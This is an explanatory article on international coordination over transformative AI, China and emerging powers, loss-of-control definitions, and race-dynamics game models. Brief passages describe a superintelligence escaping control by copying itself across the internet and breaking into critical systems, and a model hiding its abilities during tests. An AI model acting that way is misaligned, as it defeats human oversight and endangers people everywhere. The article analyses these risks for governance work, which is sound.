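# International Coordination on Transformative AI and Engagement with Emerging Powers

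## What do transformative AI, international coordination and emerging powers mean?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some of the dangers researchers associate with it would spread beyond the country that developed it, such as AI systems that escape human control or help people build biological weapons. Governments began to discuss these dangers together at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

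The claim at issue is that managing transformative AI safely may require international coordination on a scale states have never achieved, and that such coordination will be out of reach unless the West understands the emerging powers, above all China, and works with organisations there.

This claim is close to the wording of *Experience with an emerging power (especially China)*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, which uses it to argue for training more specialists on those countries. The first half is qualified by "may". The second half has no such qualifier, but it matters only if the world needs this kind of coordination. A reader can doubt that need and still accept that China would have to take part.

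### Transformative AI and the terms around it

The definition of transformative AI goes back to Karnofsky's 2016 post *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, which explained the priorities of the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky meant AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This defines the AI by its effects and leaves open what kind of system would produce them. A colleague, Muehlhauser (2019), complained in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who met the definition misunderstood it. The bar is very high. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists changes already under way, including the remaking of businesses and the use of surveillance that could help authoritarian governments suppress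 dissent, and places all of them far below that bar.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are related terms that describe what a system can do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review by more than 100 experts, defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work. Either would probably be transformative, but a system with large gaps in its abilities might be too. The Trump administration, however, uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general.

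Compute is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because the models that qualify keep changing, laws need a more stable definition. California's Senate Bill 53 sets a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Such a fixed threshold tracks capability only loosely. The research group Epoch AI roughly estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold, while training xAI's Grok 3, a weaker model, took about 3.5 × 10²⁶, which is well above it.

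An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so its developer cannot recall it after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of such models as a matter of shared international interest because the risks spread across borders irreversibly and users can remove the safeguards with relative ease.

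Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. People disagree about how severe it has to be. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the definition from the *International AI Safety Report*, which reserves the term for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". At the other extreme, a chatbot that bypasses one of its own guardrails technically counts too, and a policy practitioner in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) calls the term "poorly defined to date". Researchers at Apollo Research, which studies the safety of advanced models, have proposed three bands. Deviation causes harm too limited to have national consequences. Bounded loss of control causes grave damage that people could still contain, though with difficulty. Strict loss of control is irreversible and as severe as an event can be. Bengio and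 colleagues also describe a passive form, in which people gradually lose control because they rely on AI for so many decisions, without any system breaking free.

The choice among these meanings has practical consequences. If two governments promise to warn each other of a loss of control, the promise commits them to little until they agree on which events count.

### Who builds frontier models

American companies built every model that topped Epoch AI's capabilities index between 2023 and the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

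Measurements from 2026 put China some months behind the United States but differ on whether the gap is widening. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the center probably has a political agenda and contrasts its result with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which the gap has stayed roughly constant. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire called it likely the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model from any country.

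Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports a gap of only 2.7% between the two countries' best models, a figure from Stanford University's AI Index. This is compatible with a gap of many months, because when the best scores are close together, a difference of a few per cent can represent many months of work.

A shortage of compute is one reason for the lag. Kyle Chan's April 2026 testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Brookings), attributes the shortage at Chinese laboratories to limited capital and American export controls, which are legal limits on selling or sharing a technology abroad. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also points to a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and says the lag could be as long as nine months.

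Almost no frontier developers are based outside these two countries. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, including India, Brazil, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and found that as of July 2026 none was home to a frontier developer by the Californian measure. The closest were Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada, which train and release general-purpose models but use too little compute to qualify.

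### What coordination can consist of

Coordination is any arrangement by which states adjust their actions in light of what others do. Stronger forms of coordination generally require states to give up more freedom of action.

Sharing information is the least demanding form of coordination. For example, China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE all nominated members of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report*. The 2026 edition lists no panel members nominated by the United States, Russia or South Africa.

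Warning of incidents comes next, and it requires a shared definition of an incident. Schwab and colleagues adopt the definition of a serious AI incident from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious violations of human rights, and serious harm to property, communities or the environment.

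Common testing methods let one government use another's results. For instance, the American and British governments jointly assessed Kimi K3. Shared standards go further and set out how developers should behave. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on voluntary principles of this sort through its Hiroshima Process, the first multilateral effort to single out the most advanced systems.

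Agreed prohibitions require states to give up something they might want. One proposal for such prohibitions is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose supporters ask governments to rule out uses and behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". The highest level of coordination is joint institutions, such as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body founded in Shanghai in July 2026.

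The order is only rough, since an institution that just holds conferences burdens its members less than a ban would, and states can skip steps. But the need for verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement, tends to grow towards the top. This is because a government gains little by withholding a research finding, but could gain a great deal by secretly training a model it has agreed not to train.

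Binding agreements come out of official talks, which diplomats call Track 1, between government representatives who can commit their states. These representatives speak for their governments, so they have reason to keep to approved positions. Unofficial dialogue brings together experts who have no such authority (Track 2), sometimes with officials who attend in a private capacity (Track 1.5). The experts can try out an idea and drop it again, but nothing they sign binds anyone. Some work falls between official and unofficial, such as the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments nominated its advisory panel, but the panel gives only technical feedback, and the text does not necessarily represent the view of any government.

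### Which countries are emerging powers

Broadly, an emerging power is a non-Western state whose economic, technological or diplomatic weight is large or growing. Examples include China, India, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Russia, but there is no agreement on exactly which states count.

80,000 Hours ranks China first among emerging powers by a wide margin, ahead of India, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Russia and Brazil. In its view, Russia ranks lower because it has a weaker technology industry and a much smaller economy, and India and Brazil because they seem less likely than China to lead in new technologies. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have capital, energy and AI ambitions, but rank lower because they do not compete at anywhere near China's level.

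The second list comes from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. *Emerging Powers and the Future of American Statecraft* (Chivvis and Geaghan‑Breiner, 2024) lists Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Thailand and Türkiye. Chivvis and Geaghan‑Breiner chose them mainly for the present and future size of their economies and populations, then considered diplomatic ambition, strategic importance and geographic spread. Only Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia appear on both lists. Carnegie's list excludes China because Chivvis and Geaghan‑Breiner consider it a power of a different order, and write that none of the ten countries will individually match its impact.

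Much of the difference between the lists comes from their purposes. 80,000 Hours wants to know where additional expertise would do the most good, so it counts India's many English speakers as a reason the country needs fewer new specialists. Chivvis and Geaghan‑Breiner are advising Washington on states it has neglected while focusing on China and Russia. Neither list was meant to identify the countries that matter most for AI, and neither does so well on its own. Carnegie's list leaves out the UAE, and 80,000 Hours does not mention Indonesia or South Africa.

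The alternative labels also have problems. "Emerging" is a poor description of Russia, a long-established nuclear power, and now of China as well. One well-known grouping dates from 2001, when Goldman Sachs economist Jim O'Neill put Brazil, Russia, India and China together as the BRICs because of their growth; South Africa joined in 2010. Chivvis and Geaghan‑Breiner avoid "swing states" and "hedgers" because using either word would prejudge how the countries will behave. They also find "middle powers" too static. That term usually means states with real influence other than the United States and China, including rich Western countries such as Germany. Schwab and colleagues note that scholars of international relations have never agreed on its meaning. They define it specifically for AI, as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some influence over how others deploy, buy and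 regulate the models.

Some lists of emerging powers include China, which is also one of the two leading countries in AI. "Engaging emerging powers" therefore covers two different tasks, engaging China and engaging emerging powers that are not leaders in AI.

One task is to deal with a rival developer. China's companies train models close to the frontier, so an agreement with China could limit what they build, and the other side would want to know whether China was complying. The other task is to include states such as India and Brazil, which have no frontier training to restrain. These states have markets, regulators and seats in international bodies, and they face models from companies that, as Schwab and colleagues put it, they can neither license nor tax. So far they have made little use of binding law. Only 22% of the relevant provisions in the twenty jurisdictions are legally binding,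 and none of the twenty outside the European Union legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

Success at one task does not guarantee success at the other. The United States and China could reach an agreement that other governments think does not concern them, and a body with a hundred members could agree on rules that neither of the two leading countries follows.

The word "organisations" in the claim is broad too. It covers ministries that negotiate and regulate, commercial and university research laboratories, academies and think tanks that advise governments, and companies that supply chips and data centres. It also covers AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, whatever they are called. Many of these kinds of organisation appear in the credits of the *International AI Safety Report*. Its senior advisers include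 Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Teresa Ludermir of the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil. The Emirati company G42 and the Indian software industry's association, NASSCOM, reviewed drafts. Britain's AI Security Institute helped to run the secretariat, and India's minister for information technology wrote one of the forewords.

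## Why might no country be able to manage transformative AI safely alone?

A country can regulate the AI companies on its own territory, and that is enough for many harms. If a bank's software treats some borrowers unfairly, most of the damage falls where the bank does business, and the local regulator can fine the bank or make it stop. The case for international coordination concerns dangers that domestic regulation fails to control, either because they come from abroad or because a government acting alone would expect a rival to overtake it.

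### Dangers that domestic rules do not stop

A superintelligence that escaped human control would not stay in the country that built it. As Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), it could spread copies of itself over the internet, as computer viruses do, and break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. A pathogen designed with an AI model's help would travel across borders with the people it infected. In either case, a country that had banned dangerous AI would suffer along with the country that had allowed it.

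The fact that AI could cause harm across borders shows only that every country has a stake in what the builders do. If a single country built all the frontier models, its laws could deal with the danger at the source. American companies lead by some months, so strict American rules would cover the most capable systems for now. Governments can also prepare for harms they cannot prevent. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States neither try to win the race to AGI nor restrict its pace, and instead concentrate on resilience and on countering adversaries' AI-enabled weapons. Such preparation could reduce the damage from a cyberattack or an engineered epidemic, but it would do much less against a superintelligence that nobody could correct. The argument from cross-border harm is therefore strongest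 for that kind of superintelligence, which is also the danger whose likelihood is most disputed.

One careless developer can also create most of the risk that everyone faces. Suppose ten developers each release a powerful system. Nine of them run a 1% risk of catastrophe, one runs a 15% risk, and the risks are independent. The total risk is then about 22%. If the nine careful developers eliminated their own risk entirely, 15% would remain. If the careless one instead reduced its risk to 1%, the total would fall to just under 10%. A government that regulates only the careful developers therefore leaves most of the risk in place.

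Even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, and the one who most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. That count overstates the difficulty for now, because nearly all frontier developers are in two countries.

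Copying also weakens domestic safety rules, which bind the company that trains a model but not a foreign group that downloads, steals or imitates it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that experts generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where the top level means withstanding a determined attack by a well-resourced state. Distillation can give a competitor much of a model's ability without theft.

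A government acting alone can require its companies to secure their models and forbid them to publish the most dangerous ones, but it cannot prevent a release abroad. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 would have been available to download even if American law had banned publishing model weights. Even an agreement among the leading states would only delay the problem if, as Rendall and colleagues expect, better algorithms eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

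### How competition wears down safety

Even a government that recognises these dangers may hesitate to slow its own companies. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the founding model of this problem, in which several teams compete to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

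A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − E, where E is the enmity between the teams. When E is 1, a team considers its rival's success no better than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of µ/(E × n), where E is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams, or complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, both choose 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity in the two-team case removes the risk. A higher µ also makes the race safer, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

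Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can increase the risk. In the two-team case above, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and it is also 67% if both capabilities are public. When µ = 2, the risk is zero if the teams know neither capability, 33% if each knows only its own and 42% if both know both. A leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions until the rival could overtake only by taking more risk than winning is worth, and the cut is deeper when the gap is smaller. A team that does not know where it stands cannot adjust its precautions in this way.

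This result complicates the case for the mildest kind of coordination, sharing information. It applies only to knowledge of who is ahead, not to safety techniques, so it does not show that governments should share nothing. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can interfere with the trust that an agreement needs. The teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to what they later see, so the model leaves out one of the main benefits of openness.

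### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Armstrong and colleagues treat a disaster as no worse than a rival's victory under full enmity. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow a disaster to be far worse, and ask when a state would choose to pause for selfish reasons. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely.

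Their model has two states, each of which either races or pauses. Four quantities determine the better choice:

- The capability gap (Δ) is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, where a state gains nothing by coming first, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI (C) uses the value of a safe win as its unit, so C = 3 means a catastrophe three times as bad as a safe win is good.
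- Technological uncertainty (σ) represents doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the equations, however, one of the two states always wins, so σ works more like a measure of how much luck decides the winner.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses takes full precautions and may still win, in which case its superintelligence is safe. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Those surveys covered advanced AI in general. They did not measure how much risk racing adds, and they do not support the assumption that pausing reduces the risk to zero.

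The model has four possible outcomes. In "Safe Harmony", both states fear catastrophe enough to pause. In "Preemption", both race because they fear losing the race more than they fear catastrophe. In "Trust", each would pause if it could count on the other to do the same. In "Subversion", the frontrunner is far enough ahead to be willing to pause, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake it.

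Two thresholds for C separate these outcomes. Above the cooperation threshold, a state prefers to pause if its rival pauses. Above the unilateral threshold, it prefers to pause even if its rival races. For the frontrunner they are:

- cooperation threshold = [W / (1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−B)] × L − 1
- unilateral threshold = [sW / (1 − s)] × [exp(B) − 1] × L − 1

Here s is the racer's safety level of 0.85, B is the advantage from racing, equal to (1 − s)/σ, and L is the frontrunner's chance of losing when both states make the same choice. The laggard's thresholds have the same form, with its own, larger chance of losing in place of L. For two equally capable states, L is 0.5 and the formulas give these values:

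| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Racing is always better below | Pausing is always better above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C ≈ 1.59 | C ≈ 8.86 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C ≈ 0.76 | C ≈ 2.16 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C ≈ 0.81 | C ≈ 5.91 |

Between the two thresholds in each row, the states face the trust problem. A smaller winner's advantage lowers both thresholds. More uncertainty also lowers them, because it makes a racer less sure that speed will bring victory.

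Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions of C are rising, so a pause may be closer than people assume. Their evidence for this is weaker than their mathematics. Most of the government action they cite, such as the Bletchley summit and the first AI safety institutes, dates from 2023 and 2024. It shows that governments are concerned about the risk, but not that any of them would give up a lead to avoid it.

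### A worked example

In a simpler version, meant only as an illustration, two equally capable states each choose to race or pause. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1 to a state, losing without one is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both. Each state that races adds an independent 15% risk of catastrophe, and a state that races always beats one that pauses.

If both states pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, which gives it an expected value of 0.5. If only one races, it has an 85% chance of winning safely and a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If both race, the chance that neither causes a catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72.25%, and in that case each is equally likely to win. The chance of catastrophe is therefore 27.75%.

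| One state's expected payoff | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| It races | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.361 − 0.2775C |

When C is below about 2.33, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. When C = 2, for example, a state gets 0.55 by racing while its rival pauses, but only 0.5 if it pauses too. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and each gets −0.19. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would do better if neither raced.

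Above C ≈ 2.83, pausing is better whatever the rival does, because a second racer adds more danger than the chance of victory is worth. Between the two values, each state does best by matching the other. At C = 2.5, a state gets 0.5 from pausing and 0.475 from racing if the rival pauses, but −0.375 from pausing and −0.33 from racing if the rival races. The outcome then depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the real competition for superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this kind.

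The result depends heavily on the assumed risk. If racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15%, the thresholds rise to 9 and 9.5, so a government that doubts the danger has much more reason to race. The result also depends on the value of losing safely. If a safe loss is worth 0.5 instead of nothing, the thresholds fall to about 0.67 and 0.92.

C is relative to the difference between winning and losing, so a government that dreads defeat almost as much as catastrophe has a C close to zero. Such a government might not reach even a threshold below 3, although most people would consider human extinction far more than three times as bad as winning is good. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials could come to dread defeat this much, as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

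The most important assumption is that each racer adds its own risk. If only the winner's carelessness counts, as in the models of Armstrong and Roussel, two racers get 0.425 − 0.15C each, while a state that pauses against a racer still gets −0.15C. A state whose rival races therefore does better by 0.425 if it races too, however large C is, although a mutual pause remains stable above C ≈ 2.33. In Roussel's model, a high enough C can still make a state pause alone, but only because a pausing state sometimes beats a racing one, about 18% of the time for equal states in the first row of the earlier table.

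### Can racing survive the prospect of shared ruin?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) builds a model of deployment around this effect. Let V be the value of a working AGI, π the probability that it is safe, D the loss to each side from a catastrophe, I the cost of the investment, and S the share of the benefits that goes to whoever comes second. The state that deploys first expects (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other expects SπV − (1 − π)D. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels out when a state compares being first with being second.

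For example, let V = 1, π = 0.85, S = 0, I = 0.1 and D = 10. Deploying first yields −0.75 and coming second yields −1.5, so a state deploys even though it expects a loss. If D is 100, the payoffs are −14.25 and −15, and the difference is still 0.75. Tan calls the range of cases in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it widens as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

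Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that does not launch its missiles in a crisis can expect to survive if its rival also holds back, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait. In Tan's race, holding back gives no such protection, because the rival deploys anyway. If each side thinks its own AI is safer, each has an additional incentive to go first. That incentive equals D multiplied by the perceived difference in safety, so it grows with the danger.

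Tan reaches this conclusion because his states choose only between being first and being second, at the same moment and with the same level of safety. They cannot wait together while safety research improves. Tan acknowledges the contrast with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon), which considers the choice before a race begins and finds that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation. Tan's model therefore does not show that coordination is impossible, but it is a reason to attempt it early, before either side believes that the other is about to deploy.

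It also suggests that an agreement might need to share the benefits. Tan thinks a voluntary pause is unlikely to work because it doesn't change the payoffs, whereas sharing the benefits would weaken the motive to rush. With the numbers above, the state that comes second would need to receive about 48% of the benefits before deployment was no longer too early for the two states' combined interests. An equal split would remove the advantage of being first.

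*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep watching and responding to each other, and can change their development speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, which is slower than racing. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when at least one firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge. Each firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

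Fudenberg and Koh compare perpetual racing with "pacing", in which firms that are level advance no faster than safety knowledge does. Their "effective hazard" summarises how dangerous it is to race from the point where AI and safety knowledge are level. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the rate at which safety knowledge advances, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not. Between these boundaries, both racing and pacing are equilibria. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Raising g to 0.9 lowers them to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller hazard is enough to support restraint. Patience also supports restraint, because the worst risks of a race come later.

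The prospect of shared ruin deters racing here because slowing down reduces the danger. A leader that pauses gives safety knowledge time to catch up. Its rival also catches up, and then has its own profits to protect. In Tan's model, by contrast, a single state cannot make the outcome safer by waiting.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm that keeps its internal models secret for some time before release can build a lead before its rival notices. In part of the middle range, pacing lasts only if this period of secrecy is short enough, so Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator track their internal work. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge increases the danger, and openness may provoke a race when rivals have no agreement or means of response. But Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a betrayal, so openness discourages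 betrayal and can sustain an agreement.

The model is about companies, although Fudenberg and Koh write in a footnote that the results might also apply to the United States and China. For a state, subordination is not much like lost profit, and a government might accept a higher risk to avoid it. But the firms in the model ignore all the harm a disaster would do to anyone else, so a government that cared about its citizens would have more reason for restraint.

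### The case for winning the race

People who accept that racing is dangerous often conclude that their own country should race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose this view, say it rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate everyone else), that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that a rival is already racing or soon will be.

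They add three considerations in its favour. Safe AGI could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and delay would postpone these benefits. Safety researchers may need more capable models, both to study and to use as assistants. And if AI begins to improve itself quickly, a small lead could become a very large one.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to compete fiercely to stay ahead, also argues that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it by spending extra time on making its systems safe. It can then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. The model by Roussel and colleagues partly supports this argument. In one case, the frontrunner's lead is 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. When C is between about 1.35 and 3.56, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. The frontrunner still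 wins 62% of the time, but the laggard wins the other 38%, which leaves a risk of catastrophe of nearly 6%. The lead reduces the risk, and an agreement that also restrained the laggard could remove the rest.

Aschenbrenner's plan also has practical problems. Rendall and colleagues object that it assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without going to war to prevent it, and that Washington would then choose to use its lead to work on safety. They also warn that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home. The American lead is a matter of months, so it may not leave much time for safety work.

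Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first reply that a race creates several dangers. It could produce misaligned AGI, but it could also lead to a preventive war, misuse by the winner, a breakdown of societies under successive shocks or a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Solving alignment, which means making AI do what its users and designers intend, directly addresses only the first of these dangers. The rest require laws, institutions and political agreements, which take time. A race could also weaken nuclear deterrence, for example if AI made it easier to find an enemy's submarines.

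Racing would also weaken technical safety work. Tests for dangerous abilities are of little use to a country that will not stop when a model fails them. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. This is a partial objection to the claim that faster progress helps safety research, because researchers need time with advanced models as well as access to them.

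Leading in AI may bring a country less advantage than advocates of racing expect. A very large lead might be decisive, but a lead of a single generation might not, and rivals can narrow a lead through theft, distillation or sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that rapid AI self-improvement could widen the gap, but argue that it would also increase the risk of losing control of the AI.

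Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the argument in a table of payoffs. On the view they oppose, a state gets 4 if it alone races, 3 if neither does, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. Their objections lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 and for mutual racing to 1, and leave the other two unchanged. The numbers are judgements about how the outcomes rank, not measurements. Even with these changes, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is still better if the rival races. So the argument also requires that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim that it does, but take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race regardless. In their view, neither country was fully racing in 2025, since governments were investing relatively little and talent still moved between countries. In October 2026, Rendall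 and colleagues, two of whom wrote the earlier paper, still doubted that China was racing to superintelligence.

### Deterrence and doubt

Threats might restrain a rival without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each power is prepared to disable a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. A power that expected this response would gain nothing by trying. Covert sabotage and cyberattacks would come first, with missile strikes on data centres as a last resort.

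Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider deterring AI development by threat of attack worth studying but unstable. Better security could make sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective, leaving only strikes that risk nuclear war. A state might also misread activity in a rival's data centre. Better algorithms would in time reduce the need for the large, visible facilities that make good targets, so deterrence might slow the race only for a while. It also works only if both sides understand what would provoke an attack, and reaching that understanding is a form of coordination.

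Others doubt the danger itself. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that threats that are hard to imagine, as viruses once were, are not necessarily improbable. This is a fair reply to Fearon, but it does not show how likely the danger is. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

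Scepticism that AI will be decisive also weakens the case for racing. Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence. If so, coming second would not mean subjugation, the winner would gain less, and countries would give up less by holding back. Someone who expects AI to be neither uncontrollable nor decisive has little reason either to support a sweeping treaty or to take large risks to win.

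Restraint postpones the benefits of AI. Some critics of the American calls in September 2026 to slow frontier development also warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies. Both objections count against a broad moratorium if the risk is small, but neither rules out more modest coordination, such as sharing warnings.

### What the models leave out

None of these models can show how likely a catastrophe is. Their conclusions follow from numbers the modellers chose, and nobody has measured C for any government. Leaders act on the value they believe, which may differ greatly between governments. A state is also not a single player. Roussel and colleagues give the example of an American president, who must also think about the next election.

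The models by Roussel and Tan reduce the competition to a single decision, and most of them end with the first success or the first disaster. A real race could continue after one side had built a safe superintelligence, and the loser might then build an unsafe one. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) contains conflicting expert views on whether the greatest danger comes from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. A pause is also harder in practice than in theory, because each side would need some way to check that the other had stopped.

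Most of the models have only two players. Armstrong and colleagues allow for more and find that additional teams usually increase the danger, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough. Roussel and colleagues also expect more competitors to leave less room for a pause. But every additional player in these models is another developer. India and Brazil would suffer in a catastrophe without having taken part in the race, and the models' payoffs do not include their losses. For example, when Tan calculates what would be best for society, he counts the loss from ruin only twice, once for each competitor.

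Leaving these countries out of the analysis could make a pause look harder or easier to sustain than it would be. A state with chips, energy or a large market might make a pause easier to sustain by rewarding restraint or withholding help from developers that refused to show it. It might also host a company that wanted to escape an agreement's rules. And a deal that divided the benefits of AI between two powers would give other countries little reason to help enforce it.

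## What would countries have to agree on, and could compliance be checked?

In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause in AI development, arguing that "the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. An agreement could overcome that objection only if each government could tell what the other was doing. How much each would need to know depends on what they had promised to do.

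### Five levels of agreement

Under an agreement on incident alerts, a government tells others when an AI system causes serious harm or escapes its operators' control. The government gives up almost no freedom of action, but it reveals a failure and perhaps a weakness that others could exploit before anyone fixes it. The United States and China have already agreed on such a channel. Nobody can confirm that a government has reported everything. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify an agreement to detect and respond to AI emergencies today, but might be able to after five years of serious effort. Even an unverified promise has some value, though, because a government usually gains little by staying silent.

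Shared testing methods would require more of governments. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, suggests that China and the United States develop ways of classifying and assessing risks that a wider group of states could accept. A government that did this could no longer call a model safe by its own standard. It would also reveal some of what its testers know, since a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon is sensitive. Harack and colleagues therefore advise states to keep parts of their tests secret, which also makes it harder for developers to prepare a model for the tests. A model may also hide its abilities during a test, and nobody has solved this problem.

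Shared limits on dangerous uses require a state to give up something it might want in a war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) outlines a path that would begin with the United States and China promising not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems, hospitals or elections. This promise is easy to make but hard to check because it reveals almost nothing about either side's software. Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of work. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and recommends looking for narrower limits that both sides could accept.

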